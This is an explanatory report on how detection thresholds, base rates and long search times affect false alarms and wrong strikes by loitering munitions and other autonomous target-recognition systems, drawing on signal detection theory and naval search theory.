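# Detection thresholds for autonomous systems that wait for rare targets

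## Thresholds, base rates and systems that wait

A detection threshold is the strength of evidence at which a system reports that it has found its target. Smoke alarms, airport scanners and radars all have one. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also produces more false reports. This tradeoff is hardest for machines that search a long time for something rarely present. One example is the loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that can stay over an area while it or its operator looks for a target.

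The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s and 1990s and is designed to destroy air-defence radars, may have been the first such system. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how it works. An operator designates an area, and the munition flies there along a preset route and searches for radar signals within frequency bands that a person has chosen beforehand. If it finds a match, it can home in on the transmitter without direct supervision. If the radar shuts down, it can break off and go back to circling. The search can last up to nine hours, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic security. Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether any armed force has used the Harpy in this fully autonomous way.

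Israel Aerospace Industries advertises that crews can launch its Harpy loitering munition without prior intelligence on the target's location. Crews may also not know whether any radar in the area will transmit that day. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no target, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2017 survey, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

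An ordinary homing missile has far less time in which to make an error. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also attacks radars. The HARM takes about four and a half minutes from launch to detonation, while the Harpy can search for two and a half hours. The Harpy figure is probably old. With an endurance of nine hours, the Harpy can search for 120 times as long as the HARM flies. Airforce Technology's *Disruptor Loitering Munition, US* lists a newer American model with an endurance of more than 14 hours.

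Radars are fairly easy for such a machine to identify, because few other things transmit like one. Vehicles are harder, because many objects in a landscape are about the same size and shape. IAI's later models search for both. According to IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025), the Harop can spend nine hours looking for tanks, command posts and supply depots with a camera, supervised by a person who can abort the attack. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types", though it also lists a human in the loop.

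Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that in a Swedish test in January 2026 a drone selected and hit its target within a map that people had drawn. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), the drone detected several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it, while a standby pilot did not intervene. That range contained a target, but a system that waits may detect several objects when none of them is a target. Ranking would still put one of them first, so such a system also needs a rule for reporting nothing.

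### From sensor data to an alarm

Automatic target recognition is software that detects and classifies objects in sensor data without a human operator. It dates from the 1970s. SIPRI describes its principle as pattern recognition, in which the software checks whether an object's signature matches a template in a library. Weapons in 2017 used crude criteria, identifying tanks by shape and height and submarines by sound.

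Resemblance comes in degrees, so a system has to score it before deciding whether something matches its target. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical sequence for synthetic aperture radar, which makes images of the ground through cloud and darkness. Pre-screening discards background that plainly holds no target. Discrimination then separates real targets from clutter in the remaining regions, and classification identifies each target's type. Software that looks for buried explosives with ground-penetrating radar starts in much the same way, and *gprHOG and the popularity of Histogram of Oriented Gradients* (2018) describes how each suspicious location gets a score for the relative likelihood that a threat is there.

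If the number exceeds the evidence threshold, the system reports a target. Otherwise, it moves on to the next object. People have to choose the threshold because the sensor data doesn't determine it. *On Choosing Training and Testing Data for Supervised Algorithms* (2016), another work on buried threats, uses the setting that found the most targets at a false alarm rate an operator could tolerate.

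### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each comparison can end in four ways. If the object is a target, the system either reports it (a hit) or does not (a miss). If the object is harmless, reporting it is a false alarm and not reporting it is a correct rejection. Two probabilities summarise a system's performance. The hit rate is the probability that the system reports a target it inspects, and the false alarm probability is the probability that it reports a single harmless object it inspects.

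The hit rate and the false alarm probability both rise as the evidence threshold is lowered, because the system accepts more targets and more harmless objects. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm probability across the full range of thresholds. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, defined by both figures. A manufacturer who quotes only a hit rate therefore tells a buyer very little, since the buyer can't tell what false alarm probability comes with it.

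How good the available trades are depends on sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". Suppose that the scores of harmless objects form a bell curve, and that the scores of targets form another of the same width, further up the scale. Then d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Someone who knows one point on the ROC curve can work it out:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm probability)

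Here z converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve. When d′ is zero, the two bell curves coincide, and the system is as likely to report a harmless object as a target at any threshold. A hit rate of 93% with a false alarm probability of 7% gives a d′ of about 2.95, which is good by most standards. Moving the threshold does not change d′, so engineers need a better sensor, better software or a longer look to increase it.

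The false alarm probability depends as much on the harmless objects present as on the equipment. A false target is an object that resembles a target to the sensor but is harmless or may not be attacked, and the probability rises where there are many of them. SIPRI cites a finding that recognition software works reliably in good weather against an uncluttered background, and that false detections increase significantly when either condition fails. A false alarm probability therefore applies to a system in a particular setting.

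### One hundred thousand objects

The hit rate and false alarm probability do not measure how common targets are. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of inspected objects that are real targets. Suppose a system with a hit rate of 93% and a false alarm probability of 7% inspects 100,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. The base rate is one in 1,000.

| | System reports a target | System passes on | Total |
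|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Harmless object | 6,993 | 92,907 | 99,900 |
| All objects | 7,086 | 92,914 | 100,000 |

About 93 alarms are true and about 7,000 are false, so the positive predictive value, the share of alarms triggered by real targets, is 1.3%. Although the system correctly classifies 93% of everything it inspects, a munition that dived on its first alarm would strike a harmless object almost 99 times in 100.

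An alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of a target about thirteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.3%. The probability remains low because targets are so rare. If half of the 100,000 objects had been targets, the same system and threshold would have had a positive predictive value of 93%. With d′ unchanged, a stricter threshold that only one harmless object in 1,000 exceeds would cut false alarms to about 100, but it would also lower the hit rate to 44%. The system would then miss more than half of the targets, and most of its alarms would still be false.

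For this reason, a system tends to look better at a test site than it would where targets are rare. The buried-threat researchers recorded 1,967 encounters with targets at a site in the western United States. Their pre-screening software raised 1,771 alarms on targets and 640 on other things, so nearly three in four alarms were real. If the ground had the same clutter but a hundredth as many targets, the software would raise about 18 true alarms and the same 640 false ones, and fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real.

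Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, explains to American defence programme managers why developers and operators disagree about the same machine. Developers look at its hit rate and false alarm probability, but most of the alarms operators see are false, and some operators stop listening. In 1987, an Iraqi jet attacked an American warship off Bahrain, killing 37 sailors. Someone aboard had turned off an audible alarm because its beeps were a nuisance, and the radar operator was looking away when the display flashed its warning of the jet.

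Cazares's remedy is to put two systems in series. In a made-up example, a cargo scanner inspects 10,100 items, 100 of them dangerous, and raises 90 true and 500 false alarms. A second, costlier scanner examines only those 590 items and ends with 88 true alarms and 20 false ones, which lifts the positive predictive value from 15% to 81%. Part of the gain may come from using a better machine, but part comes from the base rate, which the first scanner has raised from one in 101 to nearly one in six. A cargo handler can set a box aside for the second scanner, but a munition over hostile ground may have only a few seconds for a second check. Bode and Watts report that IAI officials present the Mini Harpy, for example, as a weapon against targets that "blink" on and off.

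### Per object and per hour

A false alarm probability of 7% means that the system raises an alarm for 7% of the harmless objects it inspects, so calculating it requires a count of those objects. Cargo is easy to count. Cazares points out that the measure makes no sense for a vehicle that scans a road for buried bombs, because a road is not divided into items. There is no definite number of times that the system correctly gave no alarm. An engineer could divide the road into sections and count the empty ones, but the false alarm probability would then depend on the length of a section, which is arbitrary.

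Engineers therefore often use the false alarm rate: the expected number of false alarms per hour, or per square kilometre searched. Where objects are countable, the conversion is simple:

false alarm rate = false alarm probability × harmless objects inspected per hour

If the example's 100,000 objects pass under the sensor in nine hours, the system inspects about 11,100 harmless objects an hour and raises 777 false alarms an hour, or about one every five seconds. Over emptier country, with a tenth as many objects, the same equipment would raise 78 an hour. Cazares warns that defence documents sometimes use "false alarm rate" and "false alarm probability" interchangeably, and even confuse them with the positive predictive value. The mistake is serious for a system that waits, because its false alarms add up with every hour in the air while its false alarm probability stays the same.

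### Two thresholds

A second confusion surrounds the word "confidence". The evidence threshold applies to the score, which measures how strongly the sensor data point to a target. A posterior threshold applies to the probability that the object is a target once the system, or a person, has combined that evidence with the base rate. Bayes' rule connects them:

odds of a target after the look = odds before the look × likelihood ratio

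The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed score is for a target than for a harmless object. With a ratio of nine, the same score gives different probabilities that an object is a target, depending on how common targets are. The probability is 90% where half of all objects are targets, 50% where one in ten is, and 0.9% where one in 1,000 is.

A commander who orders an attack only at 90% certainty has set a posterior threshold, but an engineer who enters 0.9 in the software's confidence setting has usually set an evidence threshold. The two agree only if the base rate in the field equals the one built into the score, for example 50% if half the training examples were targets. At a base rate of one in 1,000, meeting the commander's threshold would take a likelihood ratio of about 9,000. Some scores called "confidence" are not probabilities. In *A large comparison of feature-based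 approaches for buried target classification* (2017), the pre-screening software gives each pixel a "confidence" that measures how much a patch of the radar image differs from its surroundings, so a buried can might score very well.

Setting a posterior threshold requires a base rate, which is hard to estimate for a waiting munition. Cazares suggests using past records or intelligence tips, and adds that the rate varies with time and place, but crews who launch a Harpy without prior intelligence have no tips to use. Sources also disagree about how predictable such weapons are. CEPA considers the Harpy's behaviour predictable, despite some risk of collateral damage, because a person sets its area and frequency range and the munition cannot change its own rules. Bode and Watts argue that a long search over a wide area makes the time and place of an attack less predictable. These views can both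 be right, because the rule determines what the munition does when it meets a given signal, while the number of harmless things that satisfy the rule depends on what is in the area during the nine-hour search.

The right threshold for a waiting system depends on how rare its targets are, how long it waits and how harmful each kind of error is. Detection and search theory provide mathematical methods for setting it. Evidence of how real searchers behave comes from laboratory experiments on people, practice in radiology and baggage screening, tests of recognition software and the record of mistaken targeting in combat.

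## Where to set the threshold for a single look

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) gave a general solution to the threshold problem in *The theory of signal detectability*. They considered an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed interval and has to decide whether it came from noise alone or from noise plus a signal. They showed that the best receiver, under any of the definitions of "best" then current, computes the likelihood ratio of the voltage. The observer only has to choose the level that the ratio must exceed to report a signal.

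### The rule from expected cost

Suppose that a system has looked at one object, and that the evidence and the base rate together give a probability P that it is a target. The system can report a target or pass on. A correct choice costs nothing, a false alarm costs C_FA and a miss costs C_miss. The expected cost of reporting is (1 − P) × C_FA, because the object is harmless with probability 1 − P. The expected cost of passing on is P × C_miss. Reporting is therefore the cheaper choice when

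P > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the posterior threshold. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives it in this form and credits the idea to Elkan. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, it is 10/11, or about 91%. The base rate does not appear in the formula.

It does appear in the evidence threshold. The condition above is the same as requiring the odds of a target after the look to exceed C_FA / C_miss. With p for the base rate, Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the evidence, and the system should report a target when

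likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [C_FA / C_miss]

The first bracket equals 1 when half of all objects are targets and 999 when one in 1,000 is. Rarity therefore raises the strength of evidence the system needs, but it doesn't change the probability at which the system should act, which is set by the costs.

*Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) treats the same rule as overturning a default. If the prior odds, before the look, are lower than the cost ratio, treating the object as harmless has the lower expected cost, so that is the default. Evidence should change it only when the likelihood ratio reaches the cost ratio divided by the prior odds. The paper also shows that, whatever the shape of the score distributions, the false alarm probability cannot exceed the hit rate times the prior odds divided by the cost ratio. With equal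 costs, at least half of the alarms are therefore true, however rare the targets, provided that the likelihood ratios are correct.

Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, reproduces a short proof by Fox that no rule has a lower expected cost than the likelihood-ratio rule. Any rule amounts to a list of the readings on which the system will report a target. Let W be the right-hand side of the likelihood-ratio rule. Minimising expected cost is then the same as maximising the hit rate minus W times the false alarm probability. Each reading on the list adds its probability under "target" to this quantity and subtracts W times its probability under "harmless". A reading's net contribution is positive exactly when its likelihood ratio exceeds W, so the best list contains exactly those readings.

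### What counts as a cost

*Sequential Search and Detection* (Pollock, 1964), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, assigns a cost to each of the four outcomes. The cost of a false alarm is then how much worse it is to report a harmless object than to pass over it, and the cost of a miss is how much worse it is to pass over a target than to report it. For a munition, the cost of a miss would include whatever the strike would have achieved, and the cost of a false alarm would include the harm done and the loss of the munition.

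Pollock's own example gets the ratio wrong. A shepherd listens to a microphone in his pasture and must decide whether to go there to hunt a wolf or go to town, where he can make a $50 sale. A wolf left alone will eat a sheep worth $100, and killing it earns a $100 bounty. Pollock treats a needless trip and an ignored wolf as equally costly, but he counts the sale twice, as income in town and again as a loss at the pasture. A needless trip costs only the $50 sale. Ignoring a wolf costs the sheep and the bounty, less the sale, which is $150. If the probability of a wolf is 50%, correcting the ratio from 1 to 1/3 raises the shepherd's hit rate from 69% to about 95% and his false alarm probability from 31% to about 73%.

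The harm from a mistake can also differ from one object to the next. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* accounts for this by setting a separate threshold for each case. A truck beside a school would then need a higher probability of being a target than an identical truck in open desert, because a false alarm there would do more harm.

### A worked example with d′ = 3

With the two equal bell curves described earlier, the rule reduces to a single cut-off score, the criterion. Let harmless objects score 0 on average and targets d′, and let β be the likelihood ratio that the system requires. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the criterion for the "ideal observer" that psychologists know from Green and Swets's 1966 textbook:

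criterion = d′/2 + ln β / d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two peaks, where the curves cross and a target and a harmless object are equally likely to produce the score. The second term moves the criterion away from the midpoint to account for how rare targets are and how harmful each kind of error is. Because β enters as a logarithm, making targets ten times rarer raises the criterion by a fixed amount, about 0.77 standard deviations when d′ = 3. Making false alarms ten times as harmful has almost the same effect.

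When half of all objects are targets and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, β is 1 and the criterion is 1.5. The hit rate is then 93% and the false alarm probability is 6.7%, close to those of the system in the earlier example. The table gives the expected results of three settings for 100,000 objects, 100 of which are targets.

| Criterion | Best when | Targets found | False alarms | True share of alarms |
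|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | Half of objects are targets, equal costs | 93 | about 6,700 | 1.4% |
| 3.80 | 1 in 1,000 is a target, equal costs | 21 | 7 | 75% |
| 4.57 | 1 in 1,000 is a target, false alarms cost ten times as much | 6 | 0.2 | 96% |

If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, moving the criterion from 1.50 to 3.80 removes almost all false alarms, but the system then finds only about 21% of the targets. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the criterion is higher still and the system finds about 6%.

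The 75% is an average over all alarms. An object that just reaches the criterion of 3.80 has a 50% chance of being a target, which is the posterior threshold when misses and false alarms are equally bad. Objects with higher scores raise the average. A commander who wants each strike to have at least a 75% chance of being correct needs a stricter criterion than one who wants 75% of all strikes to be correct.

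Switching the system off would produce 100 misses and no false alarms. If misses and false alarms count equally, the best threshold produces 79 misses and 7 false alarms, a total of 86 errors, which is only 14% fewer than with the system off. If each false alarm counts as much as ten misses, the best threshold reduces the weighted total by about 3%. Leaving the criterion at 1.50 would produce about 67 times as many errors as switching the system off.

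A better sensor helps much more than a better threshold can. At the same base rate, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, a system with a d′ of 4 would find 61% of the targets at its best threshold, and about 86% of its alarms would be true. A system with a d′ of 2 would find fewer than 1% of the targets at its best threshold.

Rare targets call for a high threshold, but it should be lower when a miss would do great harm. Landy describes this conflict in airport baggage screening, where bombs are very rare but missing one could destroy an aircraft, while a false alarm means a closer search of a suitcase and an annoyed passenger. If a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm and one bag in 1,000 held a bomb, the two brackets in the rule would cancel and the best criterion would be 1.50 again, even though almost 99% of alarms would be false.

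Medical screening works similarly. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives an illustration in which doctors order further tests when the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5%. Lowering the threshold to 2% would find 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but would also flag 50 of every 100 healthy women instead of 20. Such low thresholds make sense in screening because an alarm leads to another test, whereas a munition that attacks on its own detection strikes without one.

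### Capping false alarms

A designer who lacks either the base rate or the costs cannot calculate β. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) developed a method that needs neither. They looked for rules of behaviour under which, "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong", without hoping to know whether each separate hypothesis is true.

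In detection, Neyman and Pearson's method is to cap the false alarm probability and choose the rule with the highest hit rate among those that respect the cap. They proved that this rule is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Suppose a rival rule has the same false alarm probability but accepts a different set of readings. The readings that only the rival accepts have lower likelihood ratios than those that only the threshold rule accepts, so the rival gets fewer hits for the same number of false alarms.

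Capping the false alarm rate has a practical advantage when targets are rare. If the scores of targets and harmless objects follow bell curves of equal width, the best criterion depends only on the cap and the scores of harmless objects, not on how easy the targets are to distinguish. An engineer can therefore set it from recordings of ordinary landscape, which are much easier to collect than recordings of enemy vehicles. The buried-threat researchers took a similar approach when they fixed a false alarm rate that an operator could tolerate.

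Suppose the designer caps the false alarm probability at one in 10,000. With d′ = 3, the criterion is 3.72 and the system finds 24% of the targets. At a base rate of one in 1,000, about 70% of its alarms are true. At one in 100,000, only about 2% are, even though the false alarm probability is the same. A Neyman–Pearson design therefore controls how often harmless objects trigger an alarm, but not what fraction of alarms are false.

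Pollock also describes the minimax criterion, for a designer who knows the costs but not the base rate. The designer chooses the threshold whose worst expected cost, over all base rates, is lowest. In the example with equal costs, this threshold is 1.50, the same as if half of all objects were targets. It protects against a base rate that a waiting munition is very unlikely to encounter, but causes thousands of false alarms at the base rates the munition probably will encounter.

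### Putting a price on errors

Neyman and Pearson compared their two kinds of error to convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. Which is worse, they wrote, depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on the danger from released criminals and on current ethical views. They added that mathematics could show how to control the risks, but the balance "must be left to the investigator".

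A critic may object that no investigator can make this trade-off for a weapon, because lives and military advantage do not share a common scale. The question of how many missed radars equal one destroyed ambulance would then have no correct answer, and any number would only make an arbitrary choice look scientific.

The usual reply is that any threshold implies a weighting of wrong strikes against missed targets, even if nobody has stated it. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, call working out that weighting reverse engineering. If the probabilities are known, only a limited range of weightings could justify a given threshold. A commander who attacks at 90% certainty is acting as if a wrong strike were nine times as bad as a missed target. Keeping the criterion at 1.50 when one object in 1,000 is a target would be right only if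 a miss were 999 times as bad as a wrong strike, which few people would defend.

A Neyman–Pearson cap also implies a relative weight for misses and false alarms, though the designer may have chosen it to avoid setting one. The cap of one in 10,000 corresponds to a β of about 778. At a base rate of one in 1,000, this is equivalent to counting a miss as about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. At one in 100,000, it is equivalent to counting a miss as about 128 times as bad. The implied weight therefore changes with the place where the weapon is used.

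Kaivanto and Steel note that people may choose thresholds out of convenience or inertia, so the trade-off a threshold implies shows only which values would make it a good choice, not what anyone intended. The implied trade-off also doesn't prove that weighing harms is the right way to decide about lives. Someone who regards attacks on civilians as forbidden, rather than as a harm to weigh against hits, may prefer a cap on wrong strikes that no number of extra hits can justify exceeding. But as long as the scores of targets and harmless objects overlap, any cap above zero allows some wrong strikes, and a cap of zero may rule out attacking at all. The critic's position is therefore coherent, but it is a better argument for not using the weapon than for leaving the trade-off unstated.

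Kaivanto and Steel recount that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1956 that scientists should instead report the probability of a hypothesis and leave others to accept or reject it. A system that alerts an operator could likewise report the probability that a target is present and let the operator apply the posterior threshold. But a munition that attacks without human approval needs its threshold set beforehand.

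### Known odds, known curves and one decision

The likelihood-ratio rule is optimal only if its inputs are right. Tanner points out that each combination of signal, noise and W has a different ideal observer, so a change in any of them can change the best design. Kaivanto and Steel add that nobody can place a threshold properly without base-rate information. If a designer assumes one target per 1,000 objects and the true figure is one in 10,000, only 23% of the alarms at the criterion of 3.80 are true, instead of 75%. An engineer can correct the scores for a different base rate, but only after learning what it is.

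The curves are just as uncertain, especially at the extremes. Only about one harmless object in 14,000 scores above 3.80, and about one in 410,000 scores above 4.57. A test with a few thousand harmless objects provides almost no evidence about scores that high, so the designer has to trust that the bell curve still holds there.

False targets can lower the share of alarms that are real. Suppose that 100 of the 99,900 harmless objects are decoys or civilian vehicles whose scores follow the same curve as those of real targets. At a threshold of 3.80, they add 21 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real falls from 75% to 43%. Raising the threshold to 4.57 lifts the share only to 49%. No threshold on this score can bring it above 50%, because there are as many lookalikes as real targets and raising the threshold removes both at the same rate. Only different evidence, such as data from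 another sensor or the judgment of a person who knows the area, could separate them.

The rule can also require more than one cut-off. Landy shows that if targets' scores vary more than those of harmless objects, very low scores, like very high ones, can be more likely to come from a target than from a harmless one, so the ideal observer says "yes" to both extremes. A designer who adjusts only one cut-off would miss this rule.

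Finally, the calculation covers one object and one final decision. Pollock criticised the detection theory of the time for this restriction, because a real searcher can wait and take another measurement. A munition that doesn't attack an object may be able to look again, whereas one that attacks gives up every target it might have found later. When the system repeats the decision thousands of times, even a very small false alarm probability can make at least one false alarm likely.

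## How false alarms build up during a long search

The longer a search runs, the more likely it is to produce at least one false alarm. But the chance that a particular alarm is false may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how the system covers the ground and whether a target is sure to be there.

### At least one false alarm

Take a system with a false alarm rate of 0.05 per hour, or one every 20 hours on average. Divide a search of T hours into n intervals so short that none is likely to contain two false alarms, and assume that what happens in one interval has no effect on the others. The chance of no false alarm in any interval is (1 − rate × T/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rate × T) as the intervals shrink. Therefore

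chance of at least one false alarm by time T = 1 − exp(−rate × T)

If false alarms occur independently at a constant average rate of one every 20 hours, they form a Poisson process. A search lasting four and a half minutes, the length of the HARM's flight, then has a 0.4% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance rises to 36% for a nine-hour search and about 50% for a 14-hour search.

The false alarm rate can vary during a search. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) models a munition that flies over a strip of ground and attacks the first object it classifies as a target. The exponent in this model sums the false alarm rate minute by minute, so a minute over cluttered ground adds more to the total.

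*Moving Like a Human* (2026) tested software that finds people in drone video, using footage with no people in it. At a permissive threshold, the software made 0.65 false detections per frame over swaying vegetation, but only 0.17 to 0.19 in two calmer videos. At a strict threshold, it made none in 4,200 frames, but that is only 140 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. Even if every frame were an independent test, software that averaged 77 false detections an hour would have a 5% chance of making none in that time.

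### Targets and false targets at constant rates

Suppose that a munition always flies over new ground and meets targets and false targets at constant average rates. The probability that an alarm is true is then

true alarm rate / (true alarm rate + false alarm rate)

In an example from Kish and colleagues, false targets are ten times as common as targets, and the munition classifies 51% of the targets it meets, and about 1% of the false targets, as targets. On a mission of the length they chose, it has a 79% chance of attacking a target and a 16% chance of attacking a false target. With the same threshold, those chances would be 22% and 4.5% on a mission a tenth as long, and 83% and 17% on one twice as long. A wrong attack is more likely on a longer mission, but 83% of attacks are on real targets whatever the mission's length.

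### What silence reveals

The situation is different for a munition that circles over one valley, because the valley may contain no targets, and each hour without a detection is some evidence that there are none.

Let λ be the number of detections per hour the system would make if a target were present, and f its false alarm rate. With a target in the valley, the chance of t silent hours is exp(−λt) × exp(−ft). Without one, it is exp(−ft). The false alarm term cancels when Bayes' rule compares the two, which leaves

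odds of a target after t silent hours = odds before the search × exp(−λt)

If P is the resulting probability that a target is present, true alarms now arrive at an average rate of λP and false ones at a rate of f, so

probability that an alarm is true = λP / (λP + f)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a target is present, the system would detect a target that is present 0.5 times an hour, and the system raises 0.05 false alarms an hour.

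| Silent hours so far | Probability that a target is present | Probability that an alarm now would be true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 83% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% |
| 4 | 12% | 54% |
| 6 | 5% | 32% |
| 9 | 1% | 10% |

The sensor and its threshold stay the same throughout the search, but after about four hours and 24 minutes of silence, an alarm is more likely to be false than true.

Most munitions that find a target in this example do so early, so the average over all attacks is less bad than the figure in the last row. If 100 munitions, each over its own valley, attacked on their first alarm, they would make about 44 correct and 17 wrong attacks in the first six hours. Another three hours of searching would add 1.4 correct attacks and 5.3 wrong ones, which is a reason to set a time limit even where no law or policy requires one.

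These figures depend heavily on the starting probability. An alarm after six silent hours would have a 76% chance of being true if the starting probability were 90% instead of 50%, and a 5% chance if it were 10%. Fanshawe (2015) likewise found in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* that the searcher's initial belief usually matters much more than the error rates when those are small. That belief may be wrong. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) distinguishes a search plan's true chance of success from the chance a searcher calculates from a subjective starting belief.

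The decline also stops if new targets can arrive. Suppose a target enters an empty valley at an average rate of 0.05 per hour and stays there. As the silence continues, the probability that a target is present levels off at 10%, and an alarm is then true half the time. True alarms occur as often as new targets arrive, so the rates are constant again, as in the previous example.

### Circling or sweeping once

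If a target is certain to be in the area and the system never covers the same ground twice, each stretch searched without a detection makes the target more likely to be in the next one, because less of the area is left to search.

Suppose a munition sweeps an area once in nine hours, reports 90% of the targets it passes and raises 0.05 false alarms an hour. If there is one target somewhere in the area, true alarms start at an average rate of 0.9/9, or 0.1 per hour, and an alarm has a 67% chance of being true. The munition has a 40% chance of searching for six hours without detecting the target. If it does, the true alarm rate is then 0.1/0.4, or 0.25 per hour, and an alarm has an 83% chance of being true. After eight hours without a detection, the chance is 91%.

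An alarm can become more believable as a search goes on, even if the area may hold no target. Fanshawe gives the example of two boxes, with a 50% chance that one of them holds an object. Each box starts with a 25% chance of containing it. If the first box is empty, the probability that there is an object at all falls to one in three, but the object can now only be in the second box, so that box's chance rises to 33%. More generally, if an error-free search of a share s of the possible places finds nothing, the probability that the area holds a target falls from π to (1 − s)π / (1 − sπ). Any target would have to be in the remaining 1 − s of the places, though, so the probability for each of those places rises.

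The flight path and the chance that the area is empty therefore both affect whether later alarms are less likely to be true. The table gives the probability that an alarm is true at the start of the search and after six hours without an alarm.

| | Target certain to be there | 50% chance of a target |
|---|---|---|
| System keeps covering the same ground | 91%, then 91% | 83%, then 32% |
| System sweeps each part once | 67%, then 83% | 50%, then 59% |

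Real searches usually fall between the two rows. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, compares a regular sweep, which finds every detectable target in one full coverage, with a random path of the same length, which finds 63% of them. He warns that real tracks tend towards the random result unless crews lay them out with great care. Satellite navigation now makes exact tracks easier, but a truck can still drive into ground that the system has already searched. A munition built to wait for a target will also have to circle, since one pass over a small area takes less than nine hours.

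### A hundred systems for an hour

The number of false alarms depends on the total hours flown by all systems. At 0.05 false alarms an hour, the expected number is five whether a hundred systems search for one hour or one system searches for a hundred hours. The chance of at least one is 99.3% in both cases. For that chance to stay below 1%, each system could raise no more than about one false alarm in 10,000 hours. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 hours of testing with no false alarms.

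A munition that destroys itself when it attacks can make at most one wrong attack, however long it flies. But a hundred such munitions, searching a hundred empty valleys, would make about five wrong attacks in the first hour.

Their alarms are more likely to be correct, however. If each valley had a 50% chance of holding a target, about 82% of the attacks in that first hour would be correct, because no munition would have searched for long without an alarm. After a single munition had circled one valley for a hundred hours without an alarm, its first alarm would almost certainly be false. An army can therefore have the same exposure to false alarms in both cases but very different shares of wrong attacks.

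Munitions with the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. If a type of tractor common in the area resembles a target, many munitions may attack tractors on the same day. For a given average number of wrong attacks, these shared mistakes increase both the number of days with none and the number of days with many.

### False contacts in search theory

Search theory grew out of the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War, and its first models left out false alarms. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, treated visual search as a series of glimpses that are "essentially independent trials". Morse, who had headed the Navy's wartime research group, applied the idea to someone looking for a book on unsorted shelves. The chance of finding the book follows the same exponential formula as the chance of a false alarm, at a rate of 100 to 200 books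 a minute. Morse found that taking down the wrong book only slows the search, because the reader can put it back.

In *Search Procedures in the Presence of False Contacts*, a report for the Office of Naval Research, Dobbie (1974) reviewed the little work that considered false alarms and credited the first serious attempt to Lawrence Stone and James Stanshine. In their model, a sonar operator detects something that may be a submarine or a wreck and investigates until it is identified. If it is a wreck, the operator marks its position and moves on, so a false contact again only takes up time. McCray (2017), in *Optimal Semi-Adaptive Search with False Targets*, reports a result by Stone and colleagues that it is best to investigate each contact immediately and until it is identified if false targets follow a Poisson distribution and take no longer to identify than the real one.

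Assuming a Poisson distribution greatly simplifies the problem. Dobbie notes that it is the only distribution for which finding and removing one false target does not change the expected number remaining. With any other distribution, the best plan depends on how many false targets the searcher has already found, as *Some Search Problems with False Contacts* showed in 1973. For example, if intelligence analysts report that a valley holds exactly three decoys and a drone has identified all three, the next vehicle that looks like a tank probably is one.

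False contacts can also help locate the target. McCray imagines a search for an airliner's flight recorder, where engines and pieces of wing are false targets but tend to lie near the recorder. In more than 10,000 simulated searches, a plan that used the pattern of false contacts to estimate the recorder's position succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 68% for a similar plan that did not. Military decoys and supply trucks may also cluster around real targets, so a model that scatters them independently would mispredict alarms in both crowded and empty places.

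Dobbie recognised that a searcher in combat may be unable to investigate a contact and may have to ignore it, keep tracking it or attack. Kalbaugh (1993) took up this case in *Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets*. In this model, the searcher must decide immediately whether a contact is the target, and a "yes" ends the search. McCray suggests that the model could describe a missile choosing between a target and a decoy, which makes it the closest of these classical models to a waiting munition.

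Kalbaugh looked for the plan with the highest probability of finding the target in a fixed time. By this measure, a wrong attack is bad only because it wastes the chance of a right one, so hitting a bus counts as no worse than hitting a rock. Kish and colleagues added a cap on the probability of attacking a false target and let the threshold vary during the flight.

### Repeated looks at the same object

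Nearly all of these calculations assume that separate looks are independent. Whether that is reasonable depends on what causes the false alarms. Morse, who called false targets "ghosts", distinguished brief faults in the equipment, fixed objects such as wrecks, and moving ones such as whales. The Poisson formula fits random faults well but not fixed objects, because a system that passes over a rock on its first circuit will probably pass over it again on the next. A munition circling over the same rocks would raise most of its false alarms early, and the formula would overstate the number after that. New vehicles driving into the area would keep the rate up.

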